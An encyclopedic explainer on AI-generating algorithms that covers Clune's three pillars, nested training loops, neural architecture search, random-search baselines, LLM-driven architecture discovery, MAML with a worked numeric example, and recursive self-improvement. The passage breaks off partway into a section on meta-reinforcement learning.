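# AI-generating algorithms: producing capable AI systems by automated search instead of direct design

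## Background: searching for a system instead of designing it

An AI-generating algorithm is a search procedure, designed by people, that produces AI systems. It generates candidate systems, evaluates them, builds on some of them and repeats. The computer scientist Jeff Clune named the idea in *AI-GAs* (2019) and contrasted it with the usual practice, in which researchers invent the parts of an intelligent machine themselves. Ordinary machine learning already automates one part of this work.

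### What people fix and what training sets

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", by passing numbers through layers of connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. People normally decide everything else before training starts.

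The architecture of a network is how many layers it has, how wide they are and what connects to what. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on two language models, shows how few of these choices there are compared with the numbers that training sets. For the larger model, the engineers chose 61 layers and a hidden dimension of 7,168, which means that the model represents each piece of text as a list of 7,168 numbers as it moves from layer to layer. These and a short list of similar choices fixed the architecture. Training then had to find values for 1.6 trillion parameters (the weights and other adjustable numbers). The model uses 49 billion of them on any one piece of text.

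The learning algorithm is the rule for changing the weights, usually gradient descent. A computer measures the error on some examples, works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower it, moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Someone has to choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of the step. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020) write in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* that a model typically learns its task from scratch, using a fixed learning algorithm that people designed.

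People also choose what the system learns from. For a network that sorts photographs, this is a collection of photographs with labels. A system that has to act, such as a walking robot or a game player, learns in an environment, a world or task (usually a simulated one) where it can try things out. The system that acts is the agent, and its policy is the rule that gives an action for each situation. As the agent acts, the environment returns a reward, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as a single number indicating how well the agent is performing. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error on that number. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the goal as finding the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward:

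$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $R$ is the reward function and $s_0$ is the starting point. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance, since the same policy can earn different rewards on different runs. For a walking robot, a designer might write an $R$ that gives one point per metre and subtracts a little for energy spent. Clune counts the reward function as part of the environment because it defines success there.

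Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a scheme in which the model generates answers, a program checks them, and the learning algorithm updates the model from the resulting rewards. Here the language model is the policy, and the problems and the checker are the environment.

A foundation model is a large model that is trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. Large language models are the best-known examples. Bommasani and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is incomplete on its own and serves as a common basis for more specific ones. Most of the training needs no human labels, because the model learns by predicting missing parts of raw data. The survey *Representation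 Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists this as one of the features that distinguish foundation models from earlier ones. Because a foundation model can be adapted to many uses, a search for new AI systems can start with one that is already trained and vary only what surrounds it.

Researchers design a large share of AI systems by hand. Clune listed more than fifty building blocks that general AI might need, and he called the list very partial. They include pieces of architecture, parts of the learning algorithm such as learning rates and their schedules, and aspects of the environment such as the order in which a learner encounters its tasks.

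### The cycle and its two loops

Training searches for good weights within a design somebody has already chosen. A computer can also search over designs. The simplest way is to repeat three steps: generate candidates, evaluate each one, and select which to build on.

Suppose an engineer wants a network to sort photographs and uses a search program to choose how many layers it has and whether it has shortcuts, which are connections that carry numbers past some of the layers unchanged. The program starts with three designs of 4, 6 and 12 layers, none with shortcuts. It trains each design on the same photographs, then counts how many of 1,000 new photographs each trained network labels correctly. It keeps the best design, makes two copies with one small change each, and runs the next round with the original and both copies. The scores below are invented.

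| Round | Designs and their scores | Design kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 layers: 61%; 6 layers: 66%; 12 layers: 58% | 6 layers |
| 2 | 6 layers: 66%; 5 layers: 64%; 7 layers: 69% | 7 layers |
| 3 | 7 layers: 69%; 8 layers: 70%; 7 layers with shortcuts: 68% | 8 layers |
| 4 | 8 layers: 70%; 9 layers: 68%; 8 layers with shortcuts: 69% | 8 layers |

Two processes run here at different speeds. The inner loop is the training of a single candidate, which makes thousands of small changes to the weights while the design stays as it is. The outer loop is the slower search over designs, and one step of it takes several complete trainings and a comparison. Hospedales and colleagues write this as one optimisation inside another. In a simplified form,

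$$\omega^* = \arg\min_{\omega}\, L_{\text{outer}}\big(\theta^*(\omega)\big), \qquad \theta^*(\omega) = \arg\min_{\theta}\, L_{\text{inner}}(\theta, \omega)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\omega$ for the design and $L$ for an error. The right-hand part is the inner loop: for a given design, find the weights with the lowest error. The left-hand part is the outer loop: find the design whose trained weights do best. The inner loop depends on $\omega$ but cannot change it.

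The two errors are usually measured on different data. The inner loop uses the training photographs, and the outer loop scores the result on photographs held back from training. If both used the same photographs, the search would favour networks that had merely memorised them. After hundreds of rounds, the surviving design may still score well partly because it happens to suit the 1,000 held-back photographs, so a careful experimenter keeps a further set for one final test.

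In the example, $\omega$ described an architecture, but it can be almost anything that people otherwise fix by hand. Hospedales and colleagues list searches over the starting weights, the learning rate, the whole rule for updating weights, the error measure, the training data and the settings of a simulator. The outer loop may also judge a candidate on many tasks at once. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the inner loop, which learns from the examples of one task, from the outer loop, which learns across a set of tasks. This produces a system that is good at learning new tasks of the same family, and researchers call the approach meta-learning, or learning to learn. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) compares the outer loop to evolution, which tunes the characteristics of organisms to the environments they will meet, while each animal does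 its own learning within its lifetime.

Nesting one loop inside another takes a lot of computation. The four rounds in the table require nine separate trainings to settle two simple choices. Researchers therefore often search with small, quick versions of the problem. In *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), AI agents improved the training program of a small language model, and each inner loop was a five-minute training run on one graphics processor. A hundred such runs in sequence still take more than eight hours.

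### When every small change lowers the score

After round 4, the example search is stuck. The eight-layer design scores 70%. Removing a layer gives 69%, adding one gives 68%, and adding shortcuts gives 69%. The design is a local optimum, which *Understanding fitness landscapes in morpho-evolution via local optima networks* (2024) defines as a solution that scores at least as well as all its neighbours.

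Now suppose that a network with 30 layers and shortcuts would score 90%. Shortcuts help deep networks much more than shallow ones, so a program can reach this design by adding the shortcuts first, which lowers the score by a point, and then adding layers one at a time as the score rises. A program that always keeps the top scorer discards the eight-layer network with shortcuts and never takes this route. It could try bigger changes, but the number of possible changes grows quickly with their size and most are bad. It could also store weaker candidates in an archive and return to them later.

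How common such traps are depends on the problem. In *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search*, White, Nolen and Savani (2020) counted them exactly for one small family of 15,625 architectures, using a public table of results from training every network in the family on a standard set of small photographs. They ran hill climbing from each network in turn. This method trains every design one change away from the current one, moves to the best of them, and stops when none is an improvement. They found 55 local optima, and only 6.71% of the starting points led to the best design in the family.

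Much of that difficulty came from noise. The same architecture gets a somewhat different score each time it trains, because the weights start from different random values. When White and colleagues averaged three trainings per architecture, the number of local optima fell from 55 to 21, and 47.4% of starting points led to the best design. When they replaced the scores with random numbers, there were 616 local optima and fewer than 1% of climbs succeeded. So noisy measurement creates some local optima, while others are part of the problem itself. Restarting from random designs helps with both kinds. If each attempt has a 6.71% chance of success, ten attempts have about an even chance of finding the best design. But each climb in this family requires training roughly a hundred networks, and for a large system nobody can list all the designs or know what the best one scores.

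Whether a program is a local optimum also depends on which changes count as small. Gao and colleagues gave two systems the same language-model training program, which earlier rounds had already tuned well. A single AI agent working along one line of changes made 100 attempts and found no improvement. A team of agents following several lines at once made 93 attempts and kept seven. The first of the seven changed the order of two operations inside the network, which the single agent never proposed. It had kept adjusting settings that were already near their best values. The program was a local optimum for the changes that the single agent tried, even though a different single edit could improve it.

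### What can run the outer loop

The example search resembles evolution in that it makes changed copies and keeps some of them, and many outer loops use evolutionary algorithms. But Clune points out that "evolution is not required", and researchers have used at least three other methods.

The search can use gradients when the score changes smoothly with the design. MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning), a well-known example, searches for good starting weights. As *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, its inner loop is ordinary gradient learning on a task, and its outer loop computes a gradient of how well the inner loop learned. The starting weights then move a small step in the direction that makes the next round of learning more effective. This can be very efficient because the gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights. But the computer must trace the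 effect of a change through every step of the inner training, which becomes computationally demanding and unreliable as the training gets longer. A discrete choice, such as whether to use seven or eight layers, has no gradient unless someone recasts it as a smooth quantity.

Reinforcement learning does not need a smooth score. In the experiments of *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), the outer loop trained the weights of a recurrent network, a network with a memory that carries over from one step to the next. The inner loop was the change in that memory as the network worked on a new problem. The trained network could still learn after the experimenters froze its weights, so the outer loop had produced a learning algorithm that nobody wrote. This approach takes a great deal of computation. Hospedales and colleagues note that reinforcement learning gives only rough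 estimates of which changes will improve the score, so the outer loop needs many steps, and every step contains a training run. Evolutionary algorithms also need no gradients, and they are easy to run across many computers, but the number of candidates they need rises quickly with the number of quantities to set.

In the newest method, the candidates are programs, and a language model proposes changes to them. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. The model receives the current program, a few others that scored well or work differently, and their scores. It writes a changed version, which the computer then runs and evaluates. Older automated methods mostly varied a design at random or within a set of options that people had chosen, whereas a language model can rewrite any line and draw on what it has learned from published research.

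Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of the AI company OpenAI, popularized a simple version of this in March 2026 with a program named autoresearch, which also ran the single agent in the comparison by Gao and colleagues. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reduces the recipe to a fixed dataset, a fixed measure of success, one file that the agent may edit, and an instruction to keep only changes that improve the score. Karpathy's file held about 630 lines of code for training a small language model. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. The agent was tuning a much smaller model than the one it ran on, so its own abilities stayed the same throughout.

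## What counts as an AI-generating algorithm

In 2019, Clune defined an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, as one that "automatically learns how to produce general AI". General AI here means roughly AI that is at least as smart as people, and Clune does not try to define intelligence more precisely. Karpathy's agent improved a training program by automated search, but it falls well short of this definition.

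Strictly, an algorithm is AI-generating only if it produces general AI by itself. No artificial search has yet done this, and nobody could tell from a program's code whether it eventually will. Researchers therefore also use the term loosely, for searches that automate part of the work as a step toward general AI. In *Open-ended Agent Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, a later set of lecture slides, Clune applies the phrase "AI-GA philosophy" to a program that designs agents around an existing language model.

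### The three pillars

The looser sense requires a test of how much a search automates. Clune's paper provides one by listing three things an AI-GA has to learn, which it calls pillars.

The first pillar is the architecture. Animal brains consist of many different modules with intricate wiring between them, and Clune thinks designing anything similar by hand would be daunting.

The second is the learning algorithm, which the outer loop can search for with MAML or by training a recurrent network. In theory, either method can represent any learning algorithm.

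The third pillar is the environments, including their rewards and the order in which the learner meets them. The second pillar creates the need for this one, because a system that learns how to learn has to practise on many tasks. A researcher who no longer designs learning algorithms must therefore design sets of tasks instead, and Clune proposes to automate that job too. The right order of tasks also depends on what the learner can already do.

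Clune considered the third pillar the hardest and the least studied. The 2026 survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* still calls research on it "very sparse", but cites Clune's 2019 paper for this.

The pillars overlap. One of Clune's examples is a component that shifts or rotates an image before the rest of the network processes it. An architecture search could add this component, but a recurrent network might learn to do the same thing without changing its architecture. An environment full of tilted pictures could also encourage the skill.

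In 2019 nobody had tried to combine all three pillars. Clune (2023), in the talk *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning via Quality Diversity, Open-Ended and AI-Generating Algorithms*, pointed to systems that combine the second and third. In one, from OpenAI, a network controlling a robot hand learned how to learn while solving a Rubik's cube, and a program generated new versions of the challenge. *GREMLIN* (2026) generated random games with neural networks and used them to train a learning rule. The rule became more useful, but DQN, a human-designed reinforcement learning algorithm, still did better on most games.

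### The manual path and the mimic path

Clune calls the usual way of doing AI research the "manual path" and divides it into two phases. In the first, researchers find the building blocks of intelligence. Most machine learning papers belong here, since they introduce a new block or improve an old one. In the second, researchers must combine the blocks into one machine. Papers rarely mention this phase, and Clune expects it to be extremely hard. A version of one block may work well with some blocks and badly with others, and once dozens are connected, an engineer may be unable to tell which one is causing a failure. The ambitious attempts that Clune cites combined about six to thirteen blocks, while general AI might need hundreds.

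An AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) has to find both the building blocks of an AI system and a way of combining them. This is one reason Clune thinks, with high uncertainty, that the AI-GA approach will probably reach general AI first.

Researchers on the "mimic path" try to copy the brain in as much detail as possible. Clune's main example is neuroscientist Henry Markram's work, including the Blue Brain project, which Markram led. Taking a general idea from neuroscience and building it in whatever form works is still the manual path. If a fairly simple recurrent network could do everything that a column of cortical cells does, a researcher on the manual path would use the network, but one on the mimic path would still simulate the column, because the aim is also to understand brains. Clune thinks this extra detail makes the mimic path unlikely to be the fastest.

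The line between the manual path and AI-GAs is not always clear. Clune accepts that general AI might need only a few building blocks, as physicists have sometimes replaced many separate theories with a simpler one. But he adds that a system that learns everything from a few basic principles looks more like an AI-GA than like manual engineering. This makes the prediction about which path will win hard to refute, because a system designed by people could count as a success for AI-GAs if its design was simple enough. The three pillars give a firmer test, which is whether people or an automated process chose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the tasks.

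### What people still supply

Clune writes that an AI-GA "bootstraps itself up from scratch", but it starts with materials that people choose, such as the kinds of artificial neuron a network may contain, rather than with the laws of physics and a soup of atoms. Some experiments, for example, included neuromodulatory neurons, whose output changes how fast other connections learn. These neurons can turn learning on only in the part of a network that handles the current task, so that new skills do not overwrite old ones. Clune expects that searches will eventually choose the materials too.

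People also write the search procedure. They decide how it makes changed copies of candidates, which candidates it keeps, and whether it can transfer a solution from one task to another. If the search generates environments, they need a rule for telling good environments from bad, and in 2019 Clune had only tentative ideas about that rule. They must provide the computing power too. Evolution needed an enormous amount of computation to produce human intelligence, so Clune's proposal depends on reproducing whatever made evolution work with much less computation.

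Human knowledge can reduce the computation required. The 2019 paper suggests connecting an environment generator to the internet, where it could find textbook problems to set and videos of skills to imitate. In the 2023 talk, Clune said that training on human data was the best practical way to build an AI-GA without a planet-sized computer. But a search that begins with a model trained on the internet no longer starts from scratch in any ordinary sense.

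The measure of success may be the hardest part to automate. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) finds that current automated research systems work best when people have already decided how to represent the problem and how to judge an answer. These systems can search well within those choices, and some improve their own search methods, but they do not decide when the representation or the criteria should change.

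### Evolution, open-endedness and automated machine learning

Clune says that AI-GAs are not an "evolutionary approach", mainly because evolution is only one of several ways to run the outer loop. Clune adds that many machine learning researchers have written off evolutionary methods and might reject AI-GAs by association, which is a reason to avoid the label but doesn't affect what counts as an AI-GA. An evolutionary algorithm also isn't necessarily an AI-GA. For example, one that adjusts the shape of an aircraft wing produces no AI.

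An open-ended process keeps producing new things worth learning from, with no fixed end point. Clune treats open-ended search as a separate problem from building an AI-GA. An AI-GA could aim only to produce a system that passes the Turing Test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. The search would stop when it succeeded, so it would not be open-ended. An algorithm that endlessly invented new kinds of music would be open-ended but might never produce general AI.

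Clune nevertheless expects the open-ended route to work better for a goal this ambitious. The search would keep generating and solving new challenges, and general AI would eventually appear as the solution to one or more of them. Clune thinks researchers would not have to define or measure intelligence in advance, because "we will know it when we see it". They would have to keep checking, though, since the algorithm would not test for general AI or stop when it appeared.

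Automated machine learning, or AutoML, usually tunes one part of a system for one task. The photo-sorting search described earlier, for example, adjusted only the architecture and produced a system that can only sort photographs. The same techniques could serve as the first pillar of an AI-GA, so AutoML differs from an AI-GA in the scope and purpose of its search.

Meta-learning comes closer, because it produces systems that can learn new tasks. But *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) points out that standard meta-learning assumes a fixed family of tasks, available in advance and similar to those the system will meet in use. The system is not guaranteed to handle tasks outside that family. Someone still has to choose the family, and the third pillar would automate that choice.

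### Recursive self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, the system that the process produces also helps to improve the process. An AI-GA does not need this. Let $c_t$ be the candidate system after $t$ rounds, and let $G$ be the procedure that generates changes, tests them and selects among them. A simple AI-GA can use the same procedure forever:

$$c_{t+1} = G(c_t)$$

In a recursive process the procedure changes as well, and each version helps to produce the next:

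$$(c_{t+1},\, G_{t+1}) = G_t(c_t,\, G_t)$$

Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, set two conditions for the second case. What the system keeps from earlier improvements must improve its next revision, and the component that makes the revisions must use its gains to help improve itself again. They note that a fixed procedure can keep producing better versions of a system without meeting either condition. Better results are therefore weak evidence of recursion. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) makes the same point about search, where a program may find stronger solutions without changing how it searches.

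Even an agent that rewrites its own code may not be fully recursive. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) observes that such agents may still depend on a fixed procedure for proposing and judging the changes. In that case, part of $G$ never changes. Conversely, engineers could build a system by hand and then let it improve its own methods, which would be recursive self-improvement without an AI-GA having produced the first version.

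Other researchers use broader terms. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) count any lasting update as self-improvement if it comes from signals generated by the agent's own activity. A language model that learns from its own answers qualifies, even if it uses a fixed training procedure that people wrote. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) include AI that speeds up AI research or creates better training data for the next generation of models, so people may do much of the work in each round.

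Clune has since blurred the distinction by writing of "AI-generating algorithms (aka self-improving AI)" in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, which also explains why Clune co-founded the company Recursive Superintelligence. When the company announced itself in May 2026, it predicted that the fastest path to superintelligence would be AI that recursively improves itself through open-ended algorithms, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026). An AI-generating algorithm could also be open-ended and recursively self-improving, but the 2019 definition requires neither property.

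### Hard cases

The table applies the three pillars to five cases. "Yes" means an automated process did the work a designer would otherwise have done.

| Case | Architecture | Learning algorithm | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo-sorting search | Yes, within a few options | No | No |
| OpenAI's Rubik's cube system | No | Yes | Partly: new versions of one task |
| Darwinian evolution | Yes | Yes | Mostly: organisms create new niches |
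| AlphaZero | No | No | Partly: opponents, but not the game |
| Large language model trained on human text | No | Partly: learning from examples in the prompt | No |

Clune calls Darwinian evolution the first "general-intelligence-generating algorithm". It shaped animal brains and the way they learn, and it also produced many of the challenges that animals face. Gazelles created a niche for cheetahs, and cheetahs created one for the microbes inside them. But evolution started with a planet and physics that it had not created. Nobody designed evolution, and the intelligence it produced is natural. It matters to Clune chiefly as proof that a simple search can produce general intelligence, given enough time and the right conditions.

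AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its opponent improved whenever it did, so nobody had to prepare a series of stronger opponents. Ren and colleagues describe self-play as a way for agents to create increasingly difficult curricula from their own behaviour. Creating such curricula is part of the third pillar, but people designed AlphaZero's network and learning algorithm and supplied the rules of the games and the reward for winning.

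Clune argues that self-play of this kind can never lead to general AI, because everything in the environment except the players stays fixed. More practice makes a better Go player, but no amount of Go will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry. The argument is convincing for Go, because a player can only place a stone or pass, so even a perfect policy cannot write a sentence.

The argument is weaker against self-play in a richer world. Clune allows that an AI-GA might use a single environment that contains a curriculum, and asks whether a person's life contains many learning environments or one complex one. Earth has fixed physics too. If agents could build things, trade and write to one another, they might learn far more from competing with one another than they would from playing Go. Whether self-play could be enough depends on what the fixed part of the environment allows the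 agents to do.

Large language models are harder to classify. If engineers choose a model's architecture, as DeepSeek's did, and train it by gradient descent on text that people wrote, then no outer loop has searched for the architecture, the training method or the data. Yet the trained model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Ren and colleagues regard this ability, known as in-context learning, as a form of meta-learning. Training the model to predict text has therefore also given it a way of learning that nobody programmed, which is part of the second pillar. Clune said in 2023 that people might now call the expensive outer loop of an AI-GA "pretraining".

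The objection about Go does not apply to such a model, because human writing contains poetry, calculus and computer code. But people produced that variety over centuries, and an AI-GA working from scratch would have to create something comparable itself. By the test of the three pillars, the model belongs mostly to the manual path. Clune's remark about learning everything from a few basic principles supports the opposite classification, since the recipe is short and the model gains most of its abilities in training. The pillars give the clearer answer, which would change for a later model if AI systems chose its architecture and wrote its training problems.

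## Searching for architectures and learning rules

Architectures and learning algorithms are the two pillars with the longest experimental record. In both, automated searches have matched or beaten human designs on particular tests. It is harder to tell how much of this success is due to the search and how much to the people who defined the search space.

### The parts of an architecture search

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides such a search into three parts. The search space is the set of designs the program may consider. The search method chooses which designs to try, and the evaluation method estimates how good each one is. In the photo-sorting example, the search space held networks of any depth, with or without shortcuts. The search method made small changes to the current best design, and the evaluation method fully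 trained each network, then tested it on 1,000 photographs.

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used a neural network, called the controller, to search for designs. The controller generated each design one choice at a time. For each layer, it picked the height, width and number of the filters (small windows of weights that slide across the image) from four options each, and it picked which earlier layers to connect to. The program trained the design on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and used its accuracy on 5,000 photographs held back from training as the controller's reward. When a design scored above the recent average, the controller was adjusted to make each of that design's choices slightly more likely in future designs.

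With 15 layers, the filter choices alone allow more than $10^{27}$ designs, and the controller tried 12,800 of them. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of a thousand papers, dates the field's modern revival to this work and reports that it used 800 graphics processors for two weeks.

The best network mislabelled 3.65% of the test photographs, compared with 3.74% for the best human design of a similar kind and 3.46% for another human design. But much of the improvement came from changes people made by hand. In the simplest search space, the controller found a network with an error of 5.50%. When Zoph and Le let it choose one more setting per layer, the space grew and the error rose to 6.01%. The error fell to 4.47% after they reserved two places for layers that shrink the picture and made each choice apply to a block of three layers. It fell to 3.65% after they added 40 filters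 to every layer.

In 2018, Esteban Real and colleagues at Google used evolution instead of a controller. Their program repeatedly copied a good design with a small change and discarded the oldest design rather than the worst, so a design that scored well by luck in one training run would eventually be removed. Clune cites the results as the best of their time on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

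### Random search as a baseline

Li and Talwalkar asked what these search methods add over picking designs at random. They compared random search with two leading methods: ENAS, which uses a controller like Zoph and Le's, and DARTS, which uses gradients. They used the DARTS search space and tried two ways of evaluating candidates that took little compute.

Two methods reduce the training needed to compare designs. In early stopping, every random design trains for a single pass through the data, the best quarter continue for four times as long, and so on. In weight sharing, all the candidates use parts of one large set of weights, so the program trains that set once, scores 2,000 designs quickly, and retrains only the best few from scratch.

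The table gives results for Penn Treebank, a collection of text on which a model learns to predict the next word. A perplexity of 56 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 56 words, so lower is better.

| Method | Test perplexity | Search cost (processor-days) |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS | 56.3 as published; 58.6 after retraining with the DARTS code | not known in full |
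| DARTS | 55.7 as published; 55.9 in Li and Talwalkar's own run | 2 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 2 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5; 56.5 in a second run | 1.25 |
| Best network designed by hand | 54.4 | none |

The gap between the two runs of random search with weight sharing is larger than the gap between DARTS and either version of random search. The hand-designed network has an advantage because it uses an improved output layer, which would probably help the other networks too. On CIFAR-10, random search with early stopping had an error rate of 2.85%, compared with 2.89% for ENAS.

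Earlier papers had made random search look weak by letting it try very few designs. The ENAS comparison used one random design, and the DARTS comparison on this task used eight. Li and Talwalkar used random search with early stopping to try more than 300 in the time DARTS took. They also checked 12 recent papers that introduced new search methods and found that none had released everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

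Random choice did well in the DARTS comparison, so the search space must already contain many good designs. The space for Penn Treebank has eight nodes, each of which takes its input from an earlier one and applies one of four standard functions. That allows about 2.6 billion networks, all made from parts that people already knew to work. The best of eight random designs reached a perplexity of 59.4, where lower is better. A network of similar size from Zoph and Le's earlier search, which used much more computation, had reached only 64.0, though training methods had also improved in between.

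In Zoph and Le's own comparison, their controller clearly beat random search. This is compatible with Li and Talwalkar's finding, because the search spaces differed and Li and Talwalkar's random search wasted far less time on bad designs. A clever search method helps more when good designs are rarer in the search space.

The argument over whether elaborate search methods beat simple ones has returned, now about searches in which language models rewrite programs. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that simple and elaborate systems were about equally good at finding better mathematical bounds when given the same search space, and that widening the space improved all of them. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) replies that those simple baselines did not consistently beat both Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and another leading system in any domain. The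 elaborate systems may therefore still be somewhat better.

### Architecture search by language models

A language model can write the code of a new architecture, so nobody has to list the options in advance. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, used this idea to build a system called ASI-Arch, which they applied to linear attention. Standard language models compare each piece of text with every earlier piece, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length. The search started from DeltaNet, a linear attention architecture designed by humans.

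ASI-Arch gives language models three roles. A Researcher reads summaries of past experiments, takes one of the ten best designs so far and writes a changed version. An Engineer trains it and fixes the code if it crashes. An Analyzer compares the result with related designs and writes notes for later rounds. The system ranks candidates by

$$\text{Fitness} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + J\right]$$

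where $\Delta_{\text{loss}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}$ are the improvements over DeltaNet in training error and in test scores, $\sigma$ squeezes each into a fixed range so that neither can dominate, and $J$ is a grade from 0 to 1 that another language model gives for qualities such as novelty and elegance.

The search trained 1,773 models with 20 million parameters each. Of these, 1,350 passed the first screen by beating DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art. They then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters. The best averaged 52.01 across 14 tests, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison. The whole project took about 20,000 processor-hours.

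The first version of the paper presented the system as artificial superintelligence for AI research and compared its designs to the most famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Critics replied that the winning designs might have scored well by chance, that grading by a language model rewards persuasive descriptions, and that the designs combine familiar parts. The revised abstract drops the superintelligence claim and the AlphaGo comparison.

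The published numbers partly support the first complaint. Each large model has a single score, with no measure of how much that score would vary if the model were trained again. On one test of yes-or-no questions, DeltaNet scored 60.58 and a close relative scored 53.98. That difference shifts the 14-test average by almost half a point, about half the gain that Xu and colleagues report for their best design. That design also gained 1.5 points on the tests used during the search but only a quarter of a point on six new ones. However, design rules drawn from the winners also improved three other families of models, by 0.14, 0.35 and 2.05 points, which is less likely to be the result of chance alone.

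The five winning designs also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory. DeltaNet could have learned from considerably more text in the same training time.

To assess originality, Xu and colleagues had a language model trace where each design idea came from. The system was not limited to a fixed set of options, but about 52% of its ideas came from stored notes on roughly 100 human papers. Another 38% came from its own experiments, and 10% came from neither source. Among the 105 winning designs, the share from neither source was 6.6%.

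Later systems needed fewer attempts. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a search that evaluated only 63 candidates. The best candidate adds a second, simpler memory to an existing design. The simple memory learns first, and the main one then learns only what the first got wrong. The design remained effective at 1.3 billion parameters. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model wrote a first design without a predefined search space, and on ten tasks that design alone beat the best published result. The language model improved designs quickly at first but stopped finding improvements sooner than a conventional search did. This suggests that it provides a good starting point and that systematic search is still useful afterwards.

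### MAML: learning where to start

The second pillar concerns how a network learns. MAML, the search for good starting weights described earlier, comes from Chelsea Finn and colleagues (2017). As *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning* explains, a few gradient steps on a little data from a new task should be enough for good performance on that task. In the notation used earlier, with $\omega$ for whatever the outer loop sets, the objective is

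$$\min_{\omega} \sum_{i} L_i(\theta_i), \qquad \theta_i = \omega - \alpha \nabla L_i(\omega)$$

Here $i$ numbers the training tasks, $L_i$ is the error on task $i$, and $\omega$ is the set of starting weights that all tasks share. The gradient $\nabla L_i(\omega)$ gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\theta_i$ is the set of weights after one step of practice on task $i$. As in other nested searches, the two errors are measured on different examples.

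A network with a single weight, $w$, can illustrate an update. Suppose the error is $(w-1)^2$ on task A and $4(w-5)^2$ on task B, so the ideal weights are 1 and 5, respectively. The learning rate is 0.1 and the starting weight is 3.

On task A, the gradient at 3 is 4, so one step moves the weight to 2.6 and the error falls from 4 to 2.56. On task B, the gradient is −16, so the weight moves to 4.6 and the error falls from 16 to 0.64. The total error after practice is 3.20.

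The outer loop now computes how this total would change if the starting weight were different. The gradients at the two new weights are 3.2 for task A and −3.2 for task B, but practice shrinks any change in the starting weight. On task A, 80% of the change remains after the practice step, and on task B only 20% does, because its steeper error makes learning faster. The outer gradient is therefore 0.8 × 3.2 − 0.2 × 3.2 = 1.92. With an outer learning rate of 0.1, the starting weight moves from 3 to 2.808, and the total error after practice drops to 2.86.

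Repeating this leads to a starting weight of 1.8, where the error after practice is 2.05. Ordinary training on both tasks together would settle at 4.2, because task B has larger errors. That weight gives a lower combined error before any practice, but a much higher one after a single step, 6.66. MAML's starting weight is close to the best weight for the task that is slow to learn, and practice reduces the error on the other task.

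### Learning inside a network's memory

MAML still relies on a learning rule that people wrote. In 2016, Duan and colleagues, with a method called RL², and Wang and colleagues independently replaced that rule with the activity of a recurrent network. At each step the network updates its memory:

$$h_t = f_\omega(h_{t-1}, s_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$$

The new memory $h_t$ depends on the old memory $h_{t-1}$, the current situation $s_t$, and the network's previous action $a_{t-1}$ and reward $r_{t-1}$. As in the recurrent network described earlier, the outer loop sets the weights $\omega$, which stay the same during a task. The network can still learn because its inputs include its previous action and the resulting reward.

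An experiment in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* uses this arrangement. The agent turns over tiles one at a time on a seven-by-seven board. It gains a point for a red tile, loses one for a blue tile, and gains ten for the last red one. If the red tiles form a pattern, the agent can learn it within a single board by inferring it from the first few tiles, and then avoid the blue ones.

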